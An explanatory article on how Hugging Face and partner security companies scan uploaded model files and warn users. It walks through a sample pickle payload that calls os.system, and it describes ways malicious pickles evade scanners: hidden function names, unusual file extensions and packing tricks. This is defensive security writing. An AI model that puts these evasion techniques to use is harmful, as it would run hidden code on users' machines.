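# How model hubs scan uploaded files and warn users

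## Why do model hubs scan the files people upload?

A model hub is a website where people publish trained AI models and download models made by others. The company Hugging Face runs the largest one. Anyone can open an account and upload files, and some kinds of model file can run code on the computer of whoever opens them. Hugging Face therefore scans every upload for files that might do more than load a model.

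People could not check all the uploaded files by hand. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, about three times the 996,939 that Casey, Damian and colleagues counted in August 2024 (*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, 2025). According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's own summer report, the number rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 models a day. People also could not check many of these files by looking at them. According to the documentation for *Xet*, Hugging Face's storage system, model files are typically gigabytes or larger and in a binary form that people cannot read the way they read source code.

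### From the author's computer to a stranger's

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder of files with its version history. The folder usually holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), some settings and a description page. Hugging Face keeps the history with Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. Git records each change as a commit with a unique code. A file's contents can change from one commit to the next, so a scan result applies only to the version that the scanner examined.

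Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The trained model exists as a set of Python objects in the computer's memory. The researcher calls `torch.save`, which turns those objects into a file (a step called serialisation), and then uploads the file to a repository in a commit.

As *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, a stranger who wants to use the classifier writes a short program with the library named in the model's documentation. A client library, such as Hugging Face's huggingface_hub, downloads the file. Then a loader, here `torch.load`, reads it and rebuilds the objects in memory. Downloading only copies the file's bytes, but loading it runs any harmful instructions it contains. Those instructions can reach whatever the stranger's own program can reach, including documents, saved passwords and the network.

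### How a pickle file runs code

The file in this example is an archive with a pickle inside. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the default for PyTorch weights.

A pickle is a series of instructions, called opcodes, that Python carries out in order when it loads the pickle. A small interpreter runs them and keeps its working data on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed at the top. Most opcodes do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an entry to a list, but a few can import a function from any Python module on the computer and call it.

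Python's *pickle* documentation gives a harmless example, a complete pickle only 35 bytes long:

`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

Each `\n` stands for a line break. The interpreter works through the bytes from left to right.

| Bytes | Opcode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | GLOBAL | Reads a module name, `os`, and a function name, `system`; imports the function and puts it on the stack |
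| `(` | MARK | Puts a marker on the stack |
| `S'echo hello world'\n` | STRING | Puts the text `echo hello world` on the stack |
| `t` | TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker into one set of arguments |
| `R` | REDUCE | Takes the arguments and the function off the stack, calls the function with them and puts the result on the stack |
| `.` | STOP | Ends the loading and hands back the item on top of the stack |

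The function `os.system` passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. This command prints "hello world", and the loader returns 0, the system's code for a command that finished without an error. Whoever writes the file chooses the command, and one that deletes a folder would be just as short.

Pickle stores a function's name without its code, so an attacker can call only functions already on the victim's computer. This restriction gives little protection because every Python installation includes `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page demonstrates this by inserting a call to `exec` before the data in a pickle that holds a single sentence. When the pickle is loaded, a taunting message appears on the screen, and then the sentence loads intact. An attacker could do the same to a real model with code that displays nothing, and the victim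 would get a working model with no sign that other code had run.

Attackers have uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, and almost all of them use pickle. Kellas and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of pickle models there that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the victim's machine. They also cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

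Scanning is hard because harmless models need the same opcodes. A Python class can specify a function to rebuild its objects, and the program that saves them writes the function's name and arguments into the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose files call a function that reads the weights back in. GLOBAL and REDUCE do the same thing here as in the "hello world" file. A scanner therefore cannot flag a file just because it imports and calls a function. It has to judge which functions the file names, and preferably what the file does with them.

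A scanner also has to find the pickles in a model file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes loading in three stages: the loader locates one or more pickles inside the file, the interpreter carries out their opcodes, and the resulting objects make up the model. Machine-learning libraries differ in how they pack pickles into ZIP, TAR and other archives. If a scanner unpacks an archive differently from the loader, it can miss a pickle that the loader will run.

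### Other formats, and Python files beside the weights

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the names and types of the model's tensors (grids of numbers), and then the numbers. The format has no opcode for importing or calling anything. GGUF, released in August 2023 and used mostly for large language models, also stores only data in a fixed layout. An attacker could still exploit a bug in a program that reads either format.

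Keras, another library for building neural networks, lets an author add their own Python function to a model as a "Lambda layer". The saved file can then contain the function's compiled code, whereas a pickle would hold only its name. By default, current versions of Keras refuse to load Lambda layers from the library's newer file format.

Python files shipped with a model are another way for a repository to run code on a user's computer. Developers include them mostly when a model uses a design that the standard libraries don't yet support. Hugging Face's Transformers library will download and run these files if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. This can happen whatever format the weights are in, even if they are all in safetensors.

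### How common pickle still is

Two recent counts of pickle on Hugging Face differ widely. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories above about the same download threshold and found pickle in 929, or 9.3%.

Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the repositories. Kellas and colleagues studied popular repositories of any age, including many from before safetensors existed, while Qin and colleagues studied only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, when the safer format had been available for years. Repositories also tend to keep their old pickle files. Hugging Face offers a tool that makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and proposes it to the repository's owner, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored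 the proposals. Owners who do add a safetensors version often keep the pickle for older software.

The two teams also counted pickle files differently, but this matters less. Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, which is a rough guide because extensions often used for pickle are sometimes used for other formats. Qin and colleagues also started from extensions, which gave them 10,125 suspect files, but then checked those files. They counted a file as pickle if Hugging Face's import scan had returned a valid result for it, and tested the remaining 1,266 themselves, for instance by loading them in an isolated container. These tests ruled out 580 files and left one undecided. Even if each of those 581 files had been the only suspect in its repository, counting them all as pickle would have raised the share from 9.3% to about 15%. The different extension lists may account for a little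 more, but not enough to bring the share close to 45%.

So the two figures are compatible, because they measure different things. The lower one describes what developers of popular models publish now. The higher one is a better guide to the chance that a popular model of any age comes with a pickle, although it is more than a year and a half old and has probably fallen since. In that count, repositories that offered only pickle drew over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. The most popular recent pickle that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

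Neither count covers the whole hub. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Samples of popular repositories therefore cover most of what people download but very little of what a hub has to scan. Hubs still need to scan the rest because an attacker can send someone a link to an unpopular model.

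### What a hub can do with a scan result

If a scan flags a file, the hub can warn users, block downloads or remove the file. Users can still download the file after a warning, but not after it is blocked or removed.

A hub can inform users by publishing the scan result and leaving the file available. Hugging Face does this with its import scan, which reads a pickle file without running it and lists the outside functions and classes it refers to. The list appears next to the file on the repository's pages, with suspicious entries highlighted. Hugging Face runs this scan with a tool called picklescan, alongside the antivirus engine ClamAV, and tells users that they are still responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

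Blocking a file leaves it in the repository but stops people from downloading it. The hub can block a file, or an organisation can block it for its own staff with a download gateway, a server between them and the hub.

Removal takes the file, or the whole repository, off the hub for everyone. The hub has to purge the version history or take down the repository, because if a new commit only deletes the file, people can still get it from an earlier commit. Removal doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

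The choice between warning users about a file and blocking or removing it depends partly on how often the scanner is wrong. Kellas and colleagues describe ner-english-fast, a model that picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's page marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. The researchers checked its operations and then the source code of flair, the library that produced it, and concluded that the warning was a false alarm. They point out that few users would have the time to do this for every model. Still, a user who saw the warning could investigate or ignore it and keep using the model. If Hugging Face had blocked the file on the same evidence, programs that fetch it would have failed the next time they downloaded a fresh copy. Removal would also have taken a harmless model away from its author.

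Informing users has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to see the message. The stranger in the earlier example may well have read the repository page before writing the loading program, but the program fetches the file by name and never opens that page. A colleague who runs the program a month later, after the author has uploaded a new version, doesn't open the page either.

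## What does Hugging Face's own scanner check?

To find harmful files, Hugging Face runs its own antivirus scan on every file and its own import scan on pickle files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) also lists a scan for secrets, which protects repository owners rather than people who download models by finding passwords and access keys that were uploaded by accident.

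### From commit to verdict

Scanning starts when a user commits files. Suppose the researcher with the image classifier uploads three files in one commit: the weights in `pytorch_model.bin`, a settings file and a description page. All three join a queue, and ClamAV compares each one with signatures, which are patterns its developers took from known malware. The weights file also gets an import scan because it contains a pickle.

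An antivirus scan can take up to a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning*. The file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. If it has neither, the scan may be running, queued or stopped by an error, and a visitor can't tell which. Hugging Face mentions no quarantine for new files, so anyone who downloads the weights right after the commit may get them before the first scan finishes.

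ClamAV can catch ordinary malware in a repository, but Hugging Face acknowledges that it doesn't cover pickle exploits. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded eleven test files with Hugging Face's permission, and ClamAV reported no issue with any of them. Seven of the files, including one pickle, would open a command shell on the computer that loaded them. A pickle attack can be as short as the "hello world" file, so it doesn't have to contain any pattern from known malware. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has worked on extending it to model files.

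### Reading a pickle without running it

The import scan is therefore the in-house check that matters for pickles. Hugging Face first wrote an internal tool for it. Matthieu Maitre had meanwhile started picklescan, which did the same job, and Hugging Face decided to contribute to it instead of keeping its own tool, according to its announcement of a partnership with the security company Wiz.

The scan relies on `pickletools.genops`, a function in Python's standard library. It goes through a pickle from the first byte to the last. For each opcode it gives the position, the name and whatever argument follows in the file. Python has a table of how each opcode stores its argument, so `genops` can tell where one instruction ends and the next begins. It keeps no stack, imports nothing and calls nothing. For the "hello world" pickle it produces this list:

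| Position | Opcode | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | GLOBAL | `os system` |
| 11 | MARK | none |
| 12 | STRING | `echo hello world` |
| 32 | TUPLE | none |
| 33 | REDUCE | none |
| 34 | STOP | none |

The scanner can detect the `os.system` import from the first row, and the REDUCE further down means that loading the file would call a function. The command never runs during the scan, because `genops` treats the function's name as text.

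Newer pickles often import with a different opcode, STACK_GLOBAL, which has no argument and takes the module and function names off the stack. In Hugging Face's example, the saved object belongs to a class called `Data`, and the file contains the text `__main__`, then `Data`, then STACK_GLOBAL. Since `genops` has no stack, the scanner has to go back through the earlier instructions to find the two names.

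*Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, picklescan's page in Python's public package index (PyPI), includes a sample scan of a file from a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". Picklescan reports one infected file and one dangerous import, `__builtin__ eval`. The warning is reasonable because `eval` runs text as Python code, but the report doesn't include the text that the file passes to it. Qin and colleagues criticise picklescan for this omission. Someone who wants to know whether a flagged file is harmful has to open it with another tool and work out what it does with the import.

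### Safe, doubtful and dangerous imports

Picklescan classifies each import by its name, using a list of safe functions and classes and a list of dangerous ones. An entry can cover a whole module. Picklescan classifies imports on neither list as doubtful. Hugging Face uses these lists to choose which imports to highlight beside the file.

Qin and colleagues looked up the hub's pickle scan results for 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories. The hub rated 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third of the files carried a warning, nearly always the milder "caution".

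The researchers then inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. These files call `getattr`, a function that fetches a named part of a Python object, to rebuild a piece of the model. An attacker could use the same function to fetch something dangerous, and a scanner that checks only names can't tell the two uses apart. However, the sample contained only popular files, and a malicious upload may never reach a thousand downloads a month, so the result is weak evidence of how often an "unsafe" rating is right across the whole hub.

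Unlike Picklescan, the open-source tool ModelScan relies mainly on a list of dangerous imports. Qin and colleagues built two attack files that hide the name of the function they eventually call. ModelScan reported nothing for either file, while Picklescan flagged both because each contained another import that it didn't recognise. Picklescan treats unfamiliar imports as doubtful, so it could produce a warning without determining what the files would do.

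That caution causes false alarms. When the researchers ran picklescan on 706 harmless files, it flagged 177, or a quarter. The sample consisted of the 21 "unsafe" files and another 685 for which the hub had no valid result, so the rate for pickles in general could be different.

A stricter approach would be to permit only safe imports and treat everything else as dangerous. Trail of Bits, a security company with its own pickle scanner, Fickling, argues for this in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). It points out that a complete list of dangerous imports would have to cover practically every Python library. The company also uploaded a pickle with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not detect it, so dangerous imports can evidently get through despite Picklescan's safe list.

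Trail of Bits considers an import safe only if it can't run code or lead to code running, read or change the parts of an object, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of loading. `getattr` reads parts of an object, so a list that strictly followed these conditions would also reject the harmless YOLO files.

A strict list of permitted imports rejects fewer harmless files when its writers know which imports models commonly use. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickles from the most popular repositories and found that most use the same few imports. With a list based on those files, Fickling passed 99% of the harmless files in the company's test and caught every malicious one. Qin and colleagues, however, found that Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned. They blame its default list, which permits only a few basic Python types, so the two teams were probably testing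 different lists. The company's figure is probably somewhat high, because the list and the harmless test files both came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the malicious files were harmless ones with an attack added.

Hugging Face has suggested a similar list in its documentation, under the heading of potential solutions. It says that it maintains its current lists on a best-effort basis and doesn't actively audit Python packages for safety, and it asks users to write in if they think something is unsafe. A "safe" result from the import scan therefore means that the scanner found only imports that the lists treat as safe, not necessarily that anyone at Hugging Face has looked at the file.

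### Old files and new lists

In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page listed commits and visits to a repository's page as triggers for a scan. By July 2026, the company had dropped visits, and the page now mentions only commits.

This matters for files that nobody has changed in years. Under the old wording, a visit might have triggered a fresh scan with the latest lists, although Hugging Face never said whether visits rescanned files that already had a result. The new wording gives no trigger for scanning a repository without new commits. The documentation doesn't mention rescanning after a scanner update, so users can't count on it, though Hugging Face may do it anyway. It is also unclear whether a new commit triggers a scan of the whole repository or only of the changed files.

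Picklescan's lists change between versions. According to the project's changelog, as reproduced by the software-security company Safety CLI, version 0.0.21 added everything in `pip`, Python's package installer, to the dangerous imports, and version 0.0.22 fixed further cases in which the scanner had missed an unsafe function. Version 1.0.4 has since come out. A file that imports something from `pip` and was last scanned before version 0.0.21 would probably have been marked as doubtful, since the import was on neither list. That result would now be too mild, but it would still contain a warning. A file that an older version failed to recognise as a pickle could have no warning. A false alarm can also persist if the developers later decide that an import is safe but the hub keeps showing the old result.

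Someone who distrusts an old result can run picklescan on their own computer. It accepts the name of a Hugging Face repository and scans the files there using the lists in the installed version. It exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A missing badge on the hub is less informative because it could mean that the scan failed or that it hasn't started.

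Hugging Face's in-house scans seem to cover private repositories, but the company doesn't say so outright. It writes that it scans "every file of your repositories" and makes no exception for private ones. An organisation that keeps its models in private repositories may want to ask Hugging Face whether they are scanned, or run its own scan.

### Which files count as pickles

The import scan also depends on the hub recognising that a file is a pickle. One of the malicious test files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded was a pickle with the extension `.skops`, and picklescan's result on the hub was "not a pickle". To find out why, they uploaded the same file with different extensions. The scan recognised it as a malicious pickle with `.h5`, `.onnx`, `.pkl` and `.pt`, but the result was again "not a pickle" with `.json`, `.skops` and `.keras`.

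Hugging Face says that it scans `pytorch_model.bin` and "any other pickled file", but doesn't explain how it identifies one. The scan found the pickle even under the extensions `.h5` and `.onnx`, which normally belong to other formats, so the hub can't be working from a short list of typical pickle extensions. Perhaps it skips certain extensions it associates with safer formats, but seven file names aren't enough to establish the rule. Version 0.0.22 of picklescan had already fixed a related problem, a failure to find unsafe imports in PyTorch models with unusual extensions.

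A malicious pickle with the wrong extension can still be dangerous because some loaders go by a file's contents instead of its extension. Skops is a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a machine-learning toolkit. Its `.skops` files are normally ZIP archives. Digregorio and colleagues found that a Skops function for preparing a model's description page opened any file that wasn't a ZIP archive with a loader that accepts pickles. A user of that function could have run the malicious code from a file that the hub described as "not a pickle". Skops 0.13.0 fixed this by loading such a file only if the user explicitly allows it.

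Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified in popular repositories, 685 (7%) had no valid scan result on the hub. The most popular of these, from IBM's Granite family, had 2.6 million monthly downloads. The researchers inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but visitors to those pages had no import scan to consult.

When the researchers ran picklescan directly on these 685 files, it scanned 98.4% of them. For most of the files, the problem was probably how the hub chose files for scanning or handled the scans, although a newer version of picklescan may account for some of the difference. Picklescan couldn't scan any of a different set of seven files, which other researchers had packed so that a machine-learning library would find the pickle but a scanner would not.

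### Risky formats beyond pickle

A scan of pickle imports doesn't cover the other file formats that can run code. In a 2024 study, separate from their one on safetensors, Casey and colleagues identified 13,466 files on Hugging Face in formats that can run code, including pickle. The hub had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%.

The researchers counted files in risky formats, whether or not they contained anything harmful, so the result doesn't mean that the scanner missed 62% of attacks. They also inserted their own attacks into models, which shows what an attacker could do with such files but not what the uploaded ones contained. Most pickles are harmless, and a good scanner would leave them unflagged. The 38% figure doesn't separate unflagged files that the hub had checked and found acceptable from those in formats that its import scan couldn't check. Only the files it couldn't check represent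 a gap in coverage.

Hugging Face has since narrowed that gap by adding outside scanners. According to its *Third-party scanner* page on the security company Protect AI, that company's product Guardian catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. The *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, another security company, describes a scanner that checks whether code it finds in a model file could be malicious. In tests by Digregorio and colleagues, one of their malicious Keras files passed ClamAV, and picklescan correctly labelled it "not a pickle", but Guardian rated it unsafe.

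## What do outside security companies add?

Hugging Face's import scan covers only pickles, and its antivirus scan was built for ordinary malware. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the company brought in four partners to cover more. Protect AI and JFrog scan model files with their own products. Cisco extended ClamAV to attacks inside model files. VirusTotal, Google's malware database, supplies any information it already has about a file. The hub shows the partners' results and its own beside each file.

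### Guardian's list of known threats

Protect AI came first, in October 2024, with its scanner Guardian. *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, written by one employee from each company, explained that Guardian would automatically scan every public model repository whenever someone pushed files to it. The first round would take a while, it warned, because the hub already had over a million model repositories. Hugging Face also redesigned its display of scan results to make room for several scanners, and it still invites other security companies to supply results.

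Guardian compares each file with a list of known threats, each with a code and a definition. Some, such as pickle attacks, take effect when a program loads the model. Others take effect when the model processes its first input. A third group is backdoors, hidden parts of the network that return an output chosen by the attacker when the model receives a certain input. A scan of pickle imports isn't designed to find backdoors, which can be part of the network's structure.

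The list of threats has grown since the launch. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes four additions from the first six months, including archives that write files outside the folder they are unpacked into, and files in the llamafile format, which Guardian checks for code that runs while the model is in use. By October 2025 the list had more than 25 threats across more than 20 file formats, according to Swanson's *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

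Many of the definitions start as reports from outsiders. Protect AI's huntr programme, which pays researchers for finding security flaws, received over 200 reports about model files between October 2024 and April 2025. One described a flaw in Keras that let a model file run code even with the library's safe mode on. Protect AI says Guardian warned Hugging Face's users about affected models before the flaw became public. The malicious Keras file that Guardian caught in the tests by Digregorio and colleagues used the same flaw.

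Guardian appears to run on Protect AI's servers, with Hugging Face requesting results over the network. In the 30 days before its April 2025 report, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, or about 87 a second, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. A scanner could hardly read a multi-gigabyte file in eight milliseconds, so most of these requests probably fetched results Guardian had already stored.

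Users who want more than the verdict can open the model's report in Insights DB, a public database that Protect AI launched alongside the partnership. The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025 and now hosts the database. A typical report is Palo Alto Networks' *abdelac / FakeImageModelKeras*, about a Keras model that Guardian last scanned on 17 April 2026. It contains one finding, with the code PAIT-KERAS-100, a note that a Lambda layer can run code when the model loads, and the result "suspicious". A separate page explains that type of threat. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, users can dispute a finding through the database.

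### 352,000 issues in 51,700 models

By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI counted 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per affected model. If each model is one repository, Guardian found issues in just under 4% of the repositories it scanned.

Each issue in these figures means that a file matched one of Guardian's definitions, not that it contained an attack, and some definitions fit harmless files. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* lists three criteria for the issue PAIT-KERAS-100: the model is a Keras model, it contains a Lambda layer that will run code on loading, and Guardian found no malicious code in that layer. The company also explains that another definition covers any Keras layer whose name isn't among the library's standard ones, so a researcher who invents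 a new kind of layer will add to the count.

One model can produce several issues. Palo Alto Networks' report *ScanMe / Models* lists five for a single repository, which contains at least one file uploaded just to test scanners. Guardian had also scanned an average of about three versions per repository, and Protect AI doesn't explain whether it counts an unchanged file again in each version.

Protect AI does not separate "suspicious" issues from "unsafe" ones. JFrog (2025) counted more than 28,000 "suspicious" models on the hub a month earlier. If the two companies counted models in the same way, over half of the 51,700 models Protect AI flagged were rated "suspicious" rather than "unsafe". Digregorio and colleagues cite researchers who found 91 malicious models while monitoring Hugging Face for three months. The periods and methods differ, but real attacks are probably a small fraction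 of what Guardian flags.

Newer totals don't seem to exist. In October 2025, Swanson wrote only that the platform scans "millions of models" and linked back to the April figures. An undated sales listing from the software reseller SoftwareOne puts the number of public models under continuous scanning at over 1.5 million. The hub now has about 3.2 million public models, so at the time of the April 2025 totals it was at most slightly more than half its present size.

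### How JFrog reads the code it finds

JFrog, which mainly sells software for storing and checking programs before companies release them, added its scanner to the hub on 4 March 2025. JFrog presented the scanner mainly as a fix for false alarms, which by its own count made up more than 96% of the "unsafe" ratings from pickle scanning on the hub.

According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the company's scanner covers PyTorch files, other pickles and several formats built on pickle, as well as older Keras files, TensorFlow models and GGUF. It also checks the configuration files that come with a model. It identifies a file's type from its first bytes as well as its extension, which makes it harder to hide a pickle under another name. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a pickle with the extension `.skops`, Hugging Face's import scan labelled it "not a pickle", but JFrog and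 Guardian both rated it unsafe.

JFrog automatically scans public models every few hours, according to its documentation. If its results on the hub follow the same schedule, a new file may be scanned by JFrog later than by the antivirus, which starts when the file is committed.

The method has four steps:

1. The scanner finds code embedded in the model file.
2. It extracts the code and, if the code is compiled, turns it back into readable Python.
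3. It rewrites the result in a uniform form that shows each function together with its arguments.
4. It discards the findings that turn out to be harmless and reports the rest.

The third step is the main difference from an import scan. JFrog demonstrates it on a harmless test file that other scanners on the hub had marked "unsafe". The file contains part of a YOLO model and calls `getattr(Detect, 'forward')`, which fetches the function that one part of the network uses to compute its output. An attacker could instead write `getattr(os, 'system')` to fetch `os.system`. Because JFrog's scanner examines the arguments, it can allow the first call and flag the second.

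Reading the arguments can also expose an attack that the function names don't reveal. JFrog describes a model on the hub that other scanners had rated safe. Its pickle used a function with a harmless-looking name from the Transformers library to download and load a second model, which was malicious. At the launch, JFrog said it had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. That count comes from JFrog's own evaluation.

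JFrog runs a public website, Model Threats, that explains each type of attack on its own page. The page for Lambda layers, *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*, tells readers how to check such a file themselves by opening the archive, finding the layer in the configuration file, decoding and decompiling its contents, and reading the code. Most users won't do that. JFrog Catalog will show them the decompiled code for a particular model, but it is part of JFrog's commercial platform.

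### What should a scanner say about a harmless Lambda layer?

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example builds the image classifier in Keras and adds a Lambda layer that divides every pixel value by 255. The saved file contains that division as compiled code.

Guardian should rate the file "suspicious" under its policy. Protect AI calls this a zero-trust approach and applies it to anything that can run arbitrary code, whatever the author intended. Palo Alto Networks, on its page about the threat, advises avoiding models with Lambda layers if possible. Under JFrog's policy, the scanner should extract the code, find a division and report no issue.

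If an attacker replaced the division with a command that steals passwords, both policies would call for an "unsafe" label. Guardian has a separate definition, PAIT-KERAS-101, for layers in which it detects malicious code. The companies therefore disagree mainly about whether to warn about code that looks harmless.

JFrog describes the difference less generously, writing that existing tools flag any Lambda layer without looking inside. Its example is a model on the hub whose layer starts the Windows calculator. This does no damage but shows that the model can run any command, and the hub had marked it only "suspicious". The criticism is fair for that model but too broad for Guardian, whose report on the ScanMe repository shows that the rule for malicious Lambda code was already in use in November 2024, four months before JFrog's announcement.

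Protect AI defends its caution by pointing out that attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent, so inspecting the code can't prove that a file is safe. JFrog replies, in effect, that a warning on thousands of legitimate models teaches people to ignore it. Who is right depends on how well a program can judge the particular code by reading it. Dividing by 255 leaves little room for a disguise, and a warning about it gives the user almost no information. But if a layer downloads something from the internet, whoever controls the download can change it after the scan. The malicious model that JFrog identified from its arguments downloaded its harmful part from a different repository. For such code, Guardian's policy seems better, even if today's download is harmless.

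JFrog's scanner also doesn't always follow the company's policy. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded Keras models with a Lambda layer that does nothing. Guardian rated them "suspicious", as its definition requires, but JFrog rated them "unsafe" and described them as containing malicious code.

### Cisco's changes to ClamAV

Also in 2025, Cisco updated ClamAV, a scanner the hub had used for years. Cisco announced that ClamAV could now detect dangerous code in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl` within milliseconds, and released the capability free to all ClamAV users.

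ClamAV changed in two ways. The change that matters for pickles was the addition of new signatures, which also work in older versions. Separately, version 1.5 can recognise some model formats by type. According to the developers' notes, it initially recognised only GGUF, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite files, and Pickle, PyTorch and Keras were on a list of formats to consider later. The developers also wrote that the engine would treat a recognised model file like any other binary data, because they weren't adding tools to take it apart.

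It is hard to judge how well the new signatures work. ClamAV missed the malicious pickle that Digregorio and colleagues tested. They probably ran their tests after Cisco's announcement, since they report over 2.1 million models on the hub and Cisco reports nearly 1.9 million. But the miss is weak evidence about the signatures, because it involved one pickle with an unusual extension and Cisco advertises the signatures for `.pt` and `.pkl` files.

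The partnership may also have changed who does the scanning. Hugging Face used to run ClamAV itself. Cisco announced that its Foundation AI team would provide the platform and scan every public file on the hub, not just models, and on a 2026 page Cisco still describes itself as providing that scanning. In its July 2026 documentation, Hugging Face says "we run every file" through a malware scanner and doesn't mention Cisco. Visitors still see the same "ok" or "infected" badge as before. Neither company describes a public report to accompany the badge, like those in Insights DB.

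Cisco runs a second system, Cerberus, which monitors the hub for Cisco's customers. Hugging Face notifies Cerberus when a model or dataset repository changes, and Cerberus scans the repository. Its techniques include inspecting pickles and sandboxing (running something in an isolated environment to see what it does). Cisco says the reports go to its security products. Neither of Cisco's accounts of Cerberus mentions showing results on the hub's pages, so ordinary visitors probably don't see them.

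### VirusTotal's lookup

VirusTotal runs files that people submit through more than 70 antivirus engines and keeps the results. Since 22 October 2025, the hub has shown those results for files already in VirusTotal's records. The hub identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one.

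*Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that when someone opens a page for a repository, folder or file, the hub compares file hashes with VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has analysed a file before, the hub retrieves its status, clean or malicious, and details such as how many engines flagged it. If the status is malicious, the hub links to VirusTotal's public report on the file (VirusTotal, 2025).

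xcid and bquintero's post mentions only the hash comparison when it describes the partnership's method, and it says that Hugging Face shares no raw file contents with VirusTotal. The post's summary, however, says that VirusTotal is "continuously" scanning all of the hub's public repositories, more than 2.2 million at the time. An antivirus engine can't scan a file it never receives, so this scanning is a lookup that happens when someone visits a page. Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads* could leave readers with the impression that every model is uploaded and checked by many engines, because it explains VirusTotal as a website that checks people's uploaded files this way.

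Looking up files by hash limits what VirusTotal can contribute. A newly trained classifier has unique weights, so its hash is new and VirusTotal has no record of it. The same is true of a new attack, or an old one with one byte changed. If there is no record, VirusTotal has never seen the file, which could be safe or malicious. To get an analysis, someone would have to download the file and upload it to VirusTotal themselves.

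The lookup is better suited to exact copies, such as a known password-stealing program that someone has uploaded under a new name. The hub's own scans start with a commit, but a lookup can also return a new result for an old file on the next visit if VirusTotal has changed its assessment. This assumes that the hub fetches the result each time instead of reusing an earlier one.

A VirusTotal warning isn't always independent of Hugging Face's own scans. VirusTotal's engines include ClamAV, and in October 2025 the company said it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan. If VirusTotal flags a pickle because picklescan did, the warning only repeats the result of Hugging Face's import scan.

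### What the companies gain, and who owns the scanners now

Visitors to the hub see the scan results for free, and the companies use what they learn in products they sell. Palo Alto Networks lists its partnership with Hugging Face and huntr as sources of intelligence for its model scanner. JFrog adds its findings to the database of malicious models that its customers' scans rely on. Cisco also uses its findings in its security products. VirusTotal says the arrangement will help it expand its research into attacks on AI models.

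Security companies can also use the hub to advertise. Reports in Insights DB carry a notice for Palo Alto Networks' paid product, and JFrog recommends its own services for blocking risky downloads in its announcement. These companies have a commercial interest in making the threat look large, and JFrog also has one in making its competitors look inaccurate. Their figures are still useful, but independent researchers such as Digregorio and colleagues are better placed to judge how well the scanners work.

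Ownership has changed for one of the four since the partnerships began.

| Scanner | Owner or maintainer in late 2026 | Who runs it for the hub | Most recent sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Palo Alto Networks | Palo Alto Networks | A report on a hub model from April 2026 |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog | JFrog | A page in Hugging Face's documentation, July 2026 |
| ClamAV | Cisco | Cisco, by its own account | A new version, 1.5.5, in November 2026 |
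| VirusTotal | Google | The hub looks up results that VirusTotal holds | The launch in October 2025 |

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 (Jamison, 2025), and by October it had merged Guardian's technology into a product called Prisma AIRS. It has since renamed the model-scanning part AI Supply Chain Security and extended it to agent skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Hugging Face's documentation still uses the old name, so "Protect AI" on the hub and "Palo Alto Networks" on the report refer to the same scanner.

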